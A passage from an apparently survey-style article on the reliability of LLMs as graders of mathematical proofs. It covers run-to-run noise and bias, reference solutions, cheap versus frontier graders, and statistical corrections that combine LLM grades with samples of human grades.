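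There is little direct evidence of how much authorship labels affect an LLM's score for a proof, but removing them has no drawback, so there is no reason to wait for more evidence. If the grader needs to know which solution is the accepted one, the prompt can label it the reference solution without mentioning who wrote it. A grader may still recognise a machine's solution by its headings, stock phrases or formatting, but rewriting every solution in one style to prevent this could introduce errors.

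### Repeated runs: noise shrinks, bias stays

Yagubyan found that, on average, 13.6% of pairwise verdicts changed between repeated runs at a temperature of 1. The changes were concentrated in difficult cases. For the most unstable 28% of questions, a reliable majority verdict required at least 15 runs.

Scores given with a rubric can be much steadier. In Lin's study, GPT-5.6 Luna's repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of 8% of full marks at low reasoning effort and 3.8% at high effort. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 3.8% and 2.6%. *Ask Which, Not How Good* found LLM graders more consistent with themselves than human experts were.

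A grader can easily be consistent without judging well, though. The steadiest scores in Lin's study, with a standard deviation of 1.9%, were for questions where the exam board had published no rubric. The graders gave nearly every answer to these questions about the same mark, so the scores had little room to vary.

Averaging several runs reduces random variation. Suppose a grader's score equals the correct score plus a constant bias b plus random noise with standard deviation σ. If the noise is independent between runs, the typical (root-mean-square) error of an average over k runs is

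√(b² + σ²/k).

The table gives the result for a grader that is 1.5 points too generous on a 0–7 scale and has a σ of 1 point.

| Runs averaged | Random error | Bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.58 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 1.50 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Averaging four runs instead of one makes the score slightly more accurate, but increasing the number to 100 hardly improves accuracy further. The average also looks more trustworthy than it is, because after 100 runs a flawed proof worth 3 points would have a very stable score of about 4.5.

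Voting on pass or fail can make grading worse, because it reinforces the grader's usual verdict even when that verdict is wrong. If a grader passes a particular flawed proof in 70% of its runs, the majority of five independent runs will pass it 84% of the time. If it passes the proof in only 30% of runs, voting lowers the rate to 16%.

Ospanov and colleagues give an extreme example from TROJAN-Bench. Experts gave one flawed proof 2 points out of 7, but Kimi K2.5, given a reference solution and marking scheme, gave it 7 in every attempt, so averaging or voting over those runs could not correct the score. Removing the reference and scheme from the prompt did help, as the same model then found four structural errors in the proof.

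Sunkavalli measured the two kinds of error separately on essays. Nine of 12 LLM graders reached a common standard of reliability with a single run, and the other three needed two. Much of the remaining variation came from the temperature setting. But on 977 Brazilian essays marked out of 1,000, the graders' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human scores to 189 below. Their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so comparing correlations would not have revealed this difference.

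Averaging the scores of different models can cancel some bias if some models grade too harshly and others too leniently. Here, 11 of the 12 graders were harsher than the human raters, so an average over all 12 would still be about 88 points too low.

Lin found that the choice of grading model explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores, compared with 16.7% for the Brazilian essays. Lin's exam questions mostly had official answers or explicit scoring levels, while scoring essay quality relies far more on the grader's judgement. Grading a proof with a detailed marking scheme is probably closer to grading Lin's exam questions, and scoring elegance is probably closer to grading the essays.

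Repeated runs also can't reveal a change in the grader. When Sunkavalli replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6, the scores for the same essays fell by an average of 133 points. A teacher who switched versions mid-course could mistake that for a drop in the quality of the students' work. The teacher could catch a change of this size by recording the exact version and regrading a few old solutions after every update.

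## Whether a grader must be able to solve the problem

Teachers can usually solve the problems they set. An LLM grader often can't, yet developers want to use one on solutions by stronger models, and even on problems that nobody has solved. The usual argument that this can work has three parts:

1. Checking a step is easier than finding it.
2. A proof is a chain of steps, and it is valid if every step is.
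3. A grader that can check each step can therefore grade a proof that it could never have found.

### When checking is easier

The first premise clearly holds for some tasks. If a solver writes that 8,051 = 83 × 97, the grader can confirm it with one multiplication, while finding the two factors takes a search. But if the solver writes that 8,053 is prime, the grader has to try dividing it by the 24 primes up to 89, which is the work the solver should have shown.

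*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) finds a similar split between types of task. A completed Sudoku is far easier to check than to solve, but checking the product of two matrices (tables of numbers) takes essentially the same knowledge as computing it. A quick test exists, which multiplies both sides by a random list of numbers, but the grader has to know it. Across tasks, model graders were generally more accurate where solvers were more accurate.

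The second premise describes an ideal proof. Written proofs leave out steps, and the grader has to reconstruct those steps before checking them. When a solver writes "a similar argument covers the other case", the grader has to find that argument, which may not exist.

False claims cause a different problem. Suppose a solver asserts that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards. This is true for the first 40 values, so a grader that tries a few will find nothing wrong, but n = 40 gives 1,681 = 41². A grader could deduct points because the claim has no proof, but it needs the counterexample to know that the claim can't be proved.

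Awarding partial credit requires even more knowledge of the problem. Take the equation g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. A solver who stops after showing that the sequence x, g(x), g(g(x)), … follows a fixed recurrence has done much of the proof, while one who stops after testing g(x) = ax + b has done very little of it. Both have written only true statements, so a grader can't tell them apart by checking the steps and has to know how much each idea contributes to a full proof.

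A rubric supplies some of that knowledge, but perhaps not all. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave partial credit to work that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored at 0, although both had the same rubrics. The human grades were closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

### Following the solver into a mistake

Being able to solve a problem doesn't guarantee a correct grade either. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 two weaker models' answers to each of ten mathematics questions. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, giving 20 verdicts. A verdict counted as a failure if GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct.

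With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 failed 14 times out of 20. It misgraded even elementary problems that it could solve when asked separately, because the answers it was grading misled it. Telling it to solve the problem before grading reduced the failures to 6, but in many cases it still copied the mistake into its own working because the answers were already in the prompt. When it solved the problem in a separate request and then received its own answer as a reference, it failed only 3 times.

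That reference contained nothing GPT-4 couldn't work out for itself, but it helped because GPT-4 had produced it without seeing the other answers. Twenty verdicts by a 2023 model are weak evidence on their own, but newer graders make the same kind of mistake. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-OSS-120B repeated a solver's invalid combination of inequalities and accepted it. In another proof, it invented the missing justification for a key step and passed the proof. They found both errors in all the models they examined.

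### Questions the grader can't answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether a grader needs to know the answer. Of its 200 questions, 160 are about business and finance, many requiring calculation, and 40 are about mathematics and reasoning. Six models answered every question, and three human annotators judged each answer. Five of the models then acted as graders.

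The table shows Cohen's kappa between GPT-4o and the annotators when GPT-4o had to pick the correct answer from a pair.

| Questions | No reference | GPT-4o's own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o had answered correctly | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o had answered wrongly | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

Without a correct reference, GPT-4o graded well only on questions it could answer. Its own answer improved its grading when that answer was right but worsened it when the answer was wrong, so the remedy that worked for Zheng and colleagues depends on the grader being able to solve the problem.

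Questions that GPT-4o gets wrong may also be harder to grade for other reasons, but the human reference restored most of the agreement, so missing knowledge was probably the main cause of the lower agreement. The share of correct answers can't explain the difference, because every pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer. The other four graders showed broadly the same pattern. With a human reference, the small Qwen 2.5 7B could grade better than GPT-4o did without one.

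The reference has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. On questions GPT-4o could answer, the five graders had an overall kappa of 0.46 without a reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had checked, and 0.69 with human-written ones. Kappa fell to 0.21 with deliberately wrong references. Krumdick and colleagues also found unintentional errors, either a wrong answer or invalid reasoning, in 15 of the 40 GPT-4-written references they took from Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench benchmark.

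Most of these questions have a definite answer, so a grader can check the submitted answer against the reference. A reference could help less with proofs, because a valid proof may differ from it at every step.

### Better solvers usually reject more flawed proofs

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models prove and grade university mathematics. Models wrote proofs for 200 undergraduate problems and 45 at doctoral qualifying exam level, and an automatic grader scored the proofs. The same models also judged 888 proofs that experts had already checked, without seeing the experts' analysis. The table shows five of the 11 models and settings.

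| Model | Undergraduate proof score | Doctoral proof score | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 64.5 | 48.9 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 40.0 | 96.4% | 37.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 40.0 | 78.1% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.0 | 33.5 | 91.5% | 55.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 2.2 | 95.2% | 38.7% |

Across all 11 models, the undergraduate score correlates with the share of flawed proofs rejected at about 0.6. Without Claude Opus 4.8, the correlation rises to about 0.9. Claude Opus 4.8 was the second-best solver of undergraduate problems but rejected slightly fewer flawed proofs than GPT-OSS-120B, one of the weakest solvers. Skill at proving therefore seems to help a grader catch errors, though some strong solvers still grade leniently.

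Rejecting a proof is also easier than explaining what is wrong with it. When Kong and colleagues required the model's reasons to match the experts' analysis as well, GPT-5.5's score fell from 73.3% to 55.1%.

Training can make up for some of a grader's weakness at solving problems. Kong and colleagues built their automatic grader from Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a small model that scored only 27.0 on undergraduate proofs. They trained it on about 2,000 expert annotations and some repaired proofs, then ran it eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if all eight runs did. This grader substantially outperformed GPT-5.5 on a held-out set. Its training included proofs of the benchmark's problems, so it may have learned about those problems as well as about grading.

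There is also evidence that an untrained grader can find errors in work beyond its own ability. In the study by Pandit and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote only four fully correct solutions out of 72. When it graded whole solutions to the same set of olympiad-level problems, its balanced accuracy was 78%. Its two published scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct solutions and caught about 59% of the flawed ones. It did far better than guessing but was too lenient to grade alone.

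### Small graders without a reference

Naik and colleagues compared two frontier models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with four smaller open models (two sizes each of GPT-OSS and Qwen3.5). The models judged olympiad proofs from three expert-graded datasets as correct or incorrect, with no reference solution or marking scheme. On two of the datasets, only a proof with the full 7 points counted as correct.

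Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at low reasoning effort. Consistency, meaning how often three runs gave the same verdict, varied more, by up to about 25 percentage points. The small models were less accurate mostly because they were more lenient. On average, they accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than the frontier models, but rejected valid proofs only 1.1 points more often.

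The prompt could matter more than the model. A strict step-by-step prompt lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy at high effort by 27.3 points because it made graders reject many valid proofs.

Naik and colleagues then used an AI coding agent to search for prompts that would help GPT-OSS-120B find the errors in 140 flawed proofs. With at least one of the 12 prompts, the model found the error in 137 proofs, and with the strictest prompt alone it found 108. One prompt makes use of the model's tendency to repair proofs by instructing it to look for changes a proof needs and mark the proof incorrect if it needs any. The exact counts are uncertain because GPT-5 Mini had identified the errors using correct solutions, and the researchers checked only 15 of its annotations by hand.

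Some of the 12 suspicious prompts also rejected more than a third of the valid proofs, so finding an error with one of them isn't enough for a fair grade. The researchers therefore combined five runs of a general prompt with seven specialised prompts, and passed a proof if at least eight of the 12 verdicts were favourable. On ProofBench, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and its consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%. Running the best single prompt 12 times worked less well, because the runs tended to produce the same doubts and mistakes. Merging all the instructions into one prompt helped little.

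The study concludes that grading these proofs doesn't require a frontier model. That is reasonable for average accuracy, but graders still differ in how often they pass flawed proofs, the error that matters most. On IMO-GradingBench, GPT-OSS-120B with the combined prompts passed 14% of the flawed proofs, compared with 5% for GPT-5.2 at high effort. The study also sorts graders by size, not by which problems each can solve. A small model may be able to solve many of these problems, so the results don't prove that it can grade the ones it can't solve.

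### Cheap graders with a reference proof

In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave graders a correct proof of each problem and a general rubric with the scores 0, 1, 6 and 7, but no problem-specific marking scheme. A score of 6 or 7 counted as a pass. The table shows how often each grader agreed with the human pass-or-fail decision on 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench and what one run cost in May 2026.

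| Grader | Agreement, first run | Average of four runs | Cost of 200 grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 85.1% | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 88.1% | $0.70 |
| Majority of three cheap graders | 85.5% | 87.4% | $1.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | – | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | 84.0% | – | $28.61 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 81.0% | $0.71 |
| Fail every proof | 71.5% | – | $0 |

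Two of the cheap graders matched the frontier models to within 5 percentage points. Grayzel suggests that the graders had less work to do because they had the reference, which would explain why the small models in the study by Naik and colleagues lagged behind. The two studies used different models and pass marks, so comparing them can't prove this explanation, but it fits the results of Krumdick and colleagues.

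Grayzel then ran the three cheap graders on all 1,000 proofs in the dataset and compared two ways of combining their verdicts. Human graders had passed 341 of the proofs and failed 659. The counts for the majority rule can be calculated from the published rates.

| Rule for passing a proof | Valid proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two of three graders pass it | 311 of 341 | 107 of 659 | 86.3% |
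| All three graders pass it | 265 of 341 | 45 of 659 | 87.9% |

Requiring unanimity more than halved the number of flawed proofs that got through, but the number of valid proofs rejected rose from 30 to 76. A developer using the grades to train a solver might accept this trade-off, but a student with a valid proof would not. The same trade-off appeared on ProofBench, where unanimity rejected over 40% of the valid proofs. The best single grader also changed, from DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the 1,000 proofs to Gemma-4-31B on ProofBench, so good results on one dataset are weak grounds for relying on a single cheap model.

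Requiring unanimity also helped with a single model. When a proof passed only if GPT-OSS-120B accepted it in all three grading runs, agreement rose from an average of 85.1% to 88.8%. A majority vote over the same three runs reached only 84.7%. Unanimity works better for a lenient grader because one run that notices an error is enough to fail the proof.

These results cover only pass or fail. The permitted scores exclude 2 to 5 points, and 32 of the 45 flawed proofs that passed unanimously had a human score of 4 or 5. On the sample of 200, the frontier models' rankings of proofs were also slightly closer to the human graders' rankings. The marking scheme still matters a great deal for partial credit, as the tests of ProofGrader with and without one showed.

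### Problems with no known solution

Research problems have no reference solution to give the grader. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore grade a candidate solution by how well it helps a model solve related problems with known answers. They first show the model the original problem and the candidate, expecting it to do better on the related problems if the candidate contains a sound method.

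For example, the proof about √2 relies on the false claim that any number dividing p² also divides p. A model that follows this reasoning will wrongly conclude that √4 is irrational, which can be checked because √4 = 2. The correct reason is that 2 is prime, which is also true of 3 but not of 4.

The score of a candidate C is the model's average accuracy on the related problems:

U(C) = (number of correct attempts with C in the prompt) / (total number of attempts),

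with the same number of attempts at each related problem. If the model gets 40 of 64 attempts right after reading one candidate and 22 of 64 after reading another, the scores are 0.63 and 0.34, and the first candidate is more likely to be correct.

Son and colleagues tested this on 192 research-level problems written by experts, 70 originals and 122 variants. Each original had one human solution and nine AI solutions, four correct and five wrong. One problem comes down to counting the "left cells" of a group of symmetries, and the answer is 11,504. A wrong but plausible solution counted a different feature of the group and got 170. A related problem requires the same count for another group, where the same mistake would again give a wrong number.

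The table compares two ways of grading with GPT-OSS-120B, ordinary grading on a scale of 1 to 10 and grading by consequences. Both methods used 64 runs.

| Measure | Ordinary grading | Grading by consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked solution is correct | 67.2% | 76.3% |
| A correct solution ranks above a wrong one (AUC) | 71.4% | 79.6% |
| The human solution scores above the average wrong one | 48.6% | 82.9% |

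The large difference in the last row is probably due to style, since the experts often wrote brief, intuitive solutions and LLM graders can favour longer, more conventional ones. The new method had its greatest advantage on problems that the model almost never solved. Under ordinary grading, the gap between the scores of correct and incorrect solutions shrank sharply as problems became harder, and correct solutions to these problems scored only slightly higher. The new method kept a much larger gap.

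The method has several limits. Someone has to find related problems with known answers, and the experts received about $600 for each set of problems and solutions. The related problems must also be moderately difficult. If they are too easy, the model solves them whichever candidate solution it has read, and if they are too hard, no candidate helps. On 77 contest-style problems, ordinary grading by GPT-OSS-20B ranked a correct solution first 93.5% of the time, compared with 85.6% for the new method.

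Models can write the related problems more cheaply than experts can. On two sets of graduate-level questions built this way or from related papers, the new method ranked a correct solution first in 79% and 72% of cases, compared with 43% and 45% for ordinary grading. But models also labelled these solutions, so the figures are less reliable than those for the expert-written problems.

A high score doesn't show that a proof is correct, because the related problems test whether a method leads to correct final answers, and a useful method can come with a serious gap in its justification. A correct solution can also score low if it relies on a trick that doesn't transfer. With Qwen3-235B, only 52% of the correct AI-written solutions scored above the average for their problem when graded by consequences, compared with 90% under ordinary grading. For that model, combining the two scores predicted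 correctness better than either did alone, so grading by consequences is more useful as a supplement to ordinary grading than as a replacement.

### Which premise holds

The first premise holds when the solver has written out the work and the grader judges it independently. The second rarely holds for proofs in ordinary language, but it holds for formal proofs. Without a reference, a weaker grader can therefore usefully sort a stronger solver's proofs, but it can't be trusted to confirm that a proof is valid.

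A grader with a correct reference proof can probably give a sound pass-or-fail verdict on most olympiad proofs without being able to solve the problem. Giving partial credit takes more than a reference proof, because the reference shows only one route to the solution, not how many marks an unfinished attempt by another route deserves.

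## Combining LLM grades with a sample of human grades

A lenient LLM grader can still help measure how well a solver did if experts grade a random sample of the same solutions. The sample shows how far off the LLM's average grade is, so a program can correct it.

### Correcting an average

Take the grader that passed 90 of 100 proofs when experts passed only 68. Suppose those 100 are a random sample of 10,000 proofs by one solver, and the LLM grades all 10,000 and passes 90% of them. The prediction-powered estimate of the true pass rate is

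LLM's average over all solutions + average of (human grade − LLM grade) over the sample,

where a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. The LLM's only mistakes in the sample were 22 flawed proofs that it passed, so the correction is −22 percentage points and the estimate is 68%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that this estimate is unbiased for pass-or-fail grades, however bad the grader is and however small the sample. Any single estimate can still miss because of chance.

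The LLM's grades help when the sample differs from the rest of the proofs. Here they leave the estimate at 68%, the same as the experts' own average. If the LLM had passed 87% of all the proofs but 90% of the sample, the sample would probably be slightly easier than the whole set, and the estimate would fall to 65%.

The correction is still necessary when the rate of agreement is high. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a grader with 78% agreement could overstate or understate the pass rate of a solver like this one by up to 22 points. Uncorrected pass rates are therefore certain to rank two solvers correctly only if their true pass rates differ by more than 44 points.

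Human raters also need to grade a sample of each solver's solutions, because an LLM grader can be far more lenient with one solver than with another, as o3-mini was on the 2025 USAMO.

### How much human work the LLM saves

The saving depends on r, the correlation between the LLM's and the experts' grades for single solutions. If the LLM grades far more solutions than the experts do, n human grades give as precise an average as

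n / (1 − r²)

human grades would give alone. In the example, r is about 0.49, so 100 human grades are worth about 131. The 95% margin of error shrinks from about 9.1 points to 8.0.

This formula assumes the best weighting of the LLM's grades. The weighted estimate is

human average + λ × (LLM's average over all solutions − LLM's average over the sample).

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the LLM's grades. *PPI++* (2023) describes how to choose λ from the data so that, with enough data, the estimate is never less precise than one from human grades alone. The best value is the covariance of the two sets of grades divided by the variance of the LLM's grades, which is about 0.76 here.

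The weight matters more for a grader that also agrees with experts on 78 proofs but fails 11 valid ones and passes 11 flawed ones. Its average is already right, yet the plain correction would make the estimate slightly less precise than the human grades alone. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), this happens when the variance of the LLM's grades is more than twice their covariance with the human grades. With a weight λ of about 0.49, 100 human grades combined with the LLM's grades give an estimate as precise as about 132 human grades alone. This is almost the same gain as with the lenient grader, so leniency does little harm to a corrected average.

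With very few human grades, the correction can do worse than the human grades alone. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15.

The table applies the formula to correlations from earlier sections.

| Grader and solutions | r | Most that 100 human grades could be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, discrete mathematics exam totals | 0.20 | 104 |
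| Nemotron, proofs, one run | 0.56 | 146 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, university proofs | 0.69 | 191 |
| Nemotron, proofs, average of five runs | 0.73 | 214 |
| GPT-5, calculus exam at ETH Zurich | 0.92 | 651 |

These values are optimistic for estimating a single solver's average, because a set that mixes strong and weak solvers, or includes many blank answers, usually has a higher correlation than one solver's work. Correlations between models' average scores, such as the 0.96 that Luong and colleagues report, can't go into the formula.

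### Why the saving is at most half for the strongest solvers

Dorner and colleagues prove that, for pass-or-fail grades and a random sample, no unbiased method can beat the best-weighted correction. They then work out how much it can save when the solver is at least as accurate as the grader. Let b be the share of the solver's solutions that are valid and a the share on which the LLM agrees with the experts. If

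0.5 ≤ a ≤ b, then r² ≤ 0.5.

Each human grade is then worth at most 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2 grades, so the LLM can at most halve the number of human grades needed, no matter how many solutions it grades.

The condition a ≤ b means that the grader makes at least as many mistakes as there are flawed solutions. Suppose 90 of 100 proofs are valid and the grader makes 10 mistakes. At best, it catches all 10 flawed proofs but wrongly fails 10 valid ones, so r² is 0.44 and 100 human grades are worth 180. At worst, it passes every proof, including the 10 flawed ones, and provides no information despite 90% agreement. If 99 proofs are valid and the grader makes one mistake, 100 human grades are worth 198 in the best case.

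Dorner and colleagues also calculated how many human grades the models available in 2024 could save. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, they used one model's answers as the key for marking another's. Combined with the LLM grades, each human grade was worth less than two human grades used alone, and often much less, except when leading models marked the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Newer models would give different figures, but the theorem would still hold.

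### When the limit does not apply

The most important exception is a grader that is more accurate than the solver, as in the 100-proof example, where the grader agrees with the experts on 78% of the proofs and the solver gets 68% right. A looser version of the theorem covers such cases. If the grader makes at least ε times as many mistakes as the solver, where ε is between 0 and 1, a human grade is worth at most 2/ε. Here the grader makes 22 mistakes and the solver 32, so the cap is about 2.9, well above the actual value of 1.31.

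Proof graders can often qualify for this exception on hard problems, especially with a reference solution or marking scheme. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, GPT-5 agreed with human raters on 89% of proofs, while only 36% of all the proofs were valid. The limit applies again as solvers improve. If 95% of a solver's proofs are valid, the grader would have to agree with human raters more than 95% of the time, which is more often than the raters in that study agreed with each other.

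The theorem also assumes that experts either pass or fail each solution. If the LLM gives a probability instead of a pass or fail, the best-weighted correction still can't more than double the effective sample size, under a similar condition. The theorem doesn't cover scores from 0 to 7, but n / (1 − r²) still gives the effective sample size.

Another assumption is that the solutions for human grading are drawn at random from the whole set. Experts could instead divide the solutions into groups and sample each group separately, which may save more human grading if the LLM is very accurate in some groups. In practice this seems to help little. When GPT-4 graded two stronger models' answers on MMLU, adding its grades made each human grade less than twice as useful in all 57 subjects.

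Finally, the theorem covers only unbiased methods that learn about the grader from the current samples. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead uses an estimate that includes the rates at which the grader passes good and bad outputs. If earlier tests measured those rates reliably, this could save more human grading, but the rates may differ for a new solver.

### Testing whether an LLM can replace a human rater

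An organiser may want to know whether the LLM can take a human rater's place altogether. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test for this:

1. At least three people grade the same 50 to 100 solutions, and so does the LLM.
2. The organiser sets one person aside and checks, for each solution, whether that person's score or the LLM's is closer to the remaining scores. A tie counts for both.
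3. The LLM wins against that person if its share of solutions is significantly greater than the person's share minus an allowance ε.
4. The organiser repeats this for every person, with a correction for multiple comparisons. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The allowance reflects the lower cost of the LLM. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the human raters are experts, 0.15 if they are trained workers and 0.1 if they are crowd workers.

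Suppose three experts give a proof 6, 5 and 2 points and the LLM gives it 5. To compare the LLM with the first expert, we measure each one's distance from the other two experts' scores. The root-mean-square distance is 2.1 points for the LLM and 2.9 for the expert, so the LLM is closer. Now suppose that over 100 proofs the LLM is closer on 25, the expert is closer on 30, and they tie on 45. Ties count for both, so the LLM's share is 70% and the expert's is 75%. The LLM can still win because it is allowed to trail by up to 20 percentage points, and a t-test of whether its 5-point deficit is below that limit gives a p-value of about 0.023.

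In large grading projects, each expert usually sees only some of the proofs. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to this situation. A program repeatedly draws three human scores per item, replaces one with the LLM's, and checks whether disagreement rises by more than 10%. About 100 items are often enough. Across 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, LLMs passed in 35% of 201 model-dataset combinations, or 47% when each model used its best prompt. None of the datasets consisted of graded proofs.

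Neither test can detect a mistake that people and the LLM share, such as a well-hidden gap that they all miss. An LLM that consistently grades too generously can also pass if the human raters differ from each other by more than its grades are inflated, so its averages may still need correcting.

### What the test would require for four criteria

An LLM that passes as a grader of clarity may still fail as a grader of rigour, so Calderon and colleagues recommend testing each aspect separately. On text summaries, most of the LLMs they tested passed for coherence and relevance but failed for consistency and fluency.

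For the four criteria in *MC-NEST*, three raters scoring 100 solutions would give 1,200 scores, and the test would need 12 comparisons instead of three. If every comparison had a p-value of 0.023, the LLM would pass each criterion tested separately, where the cut-off is 0.027. Correcting all 12 comparisons together, as Calderon and colleagues advise for tests in several domains, lowers the cut-off to 0.016, and the LLM would fail on all four criteria. About 120 solutions would be enough for it to pass if the shares stayed the same.

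The test on completeness could be too easy to pass if nearly all the solutions are complete, because a grader that always gave full marks would tie with people most of the time. Similarly, people gave 89% of the summaries the top score for consistency, and a small Mistral model did very well on consistency because it also gave mostly top scores. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving the rarer scores more weight.

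Human raters may agree too little on optimality for a test of an LLM grader to be meaningful. Omar and colleagues recommend using their test only if human agreement is at least 0.2 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows any number of raters. In their simulations, an LLM that answered at random could pass when agreement was below 0.1.

A course with only one lecturer can use a variant of the original test and check whether the LLM or the teaching assistants come closer to the lecturer's scores. The comparison is fair only if the assistants are competent, because weak ones would make the LLM look good.

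### Sending doubtful cases to experts

Experts can also grade the solutions on which LLM graders disagree. In Grayzel's results for three cheap graders on 1,000 proofs, a majority vote made 137 mistakes. In 108 cases, two graders passed the proof and one failed it, and 62 of those proofs were flawed. If experts had graded these 108 proofs correctly, mistakes would have fallen to 75 and agreement would have risen from 86.3% to 92.5%.

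However, all three graders passed another 45 flawed proofs, so no expert would have seen them. Repeated runs of one model can also all pass a flawed proof. Experts should therefore also check a random sample of the undisputed proofs.

Correcting an average requires that sample, because disputed proofs are not typical. The majority vote passed all 108 disputed proofs and the human graders passed 46, a difference of 57 percentage points. Subtracting this from the majority's overall pass rate of 41.8% would give a negative pass rate. Leaving out the doubtful cases isn't safe either. Dorner and colleagues warn that abstaining can bias an evaluation if the grader does it more often on good solutions than on bad ones, or the reverse.

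In a course, it makes sense to send experts the exams close to a grade boundary, where an error of a point or two could change the result. This may save only a modest amount of human grading if the teacher also wants a human to check every grade the LLM is unsure of, as with the strict confidence test at ETH Zurich.

### One student or one proof

The corrected pass rate of 68% means that about 22 of every 90 proofs the LLM passed are flawed, so each proof it passed has about a 76% chance of being valid. Someone still has to read the proofs to find out which ones are flawed.

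Subtracting the average error from every student's score can make some scores less accurate. At ETH Zurich, GPT-5 scored exams an average of 0.54 points out of 20 higher than the assistants did, but it scored strong exams slightly lower. According to the fitted line, an exam that the assistants scored at 18 would get about 17.7 from GPT-5, and the correction would lower it to 17.1.
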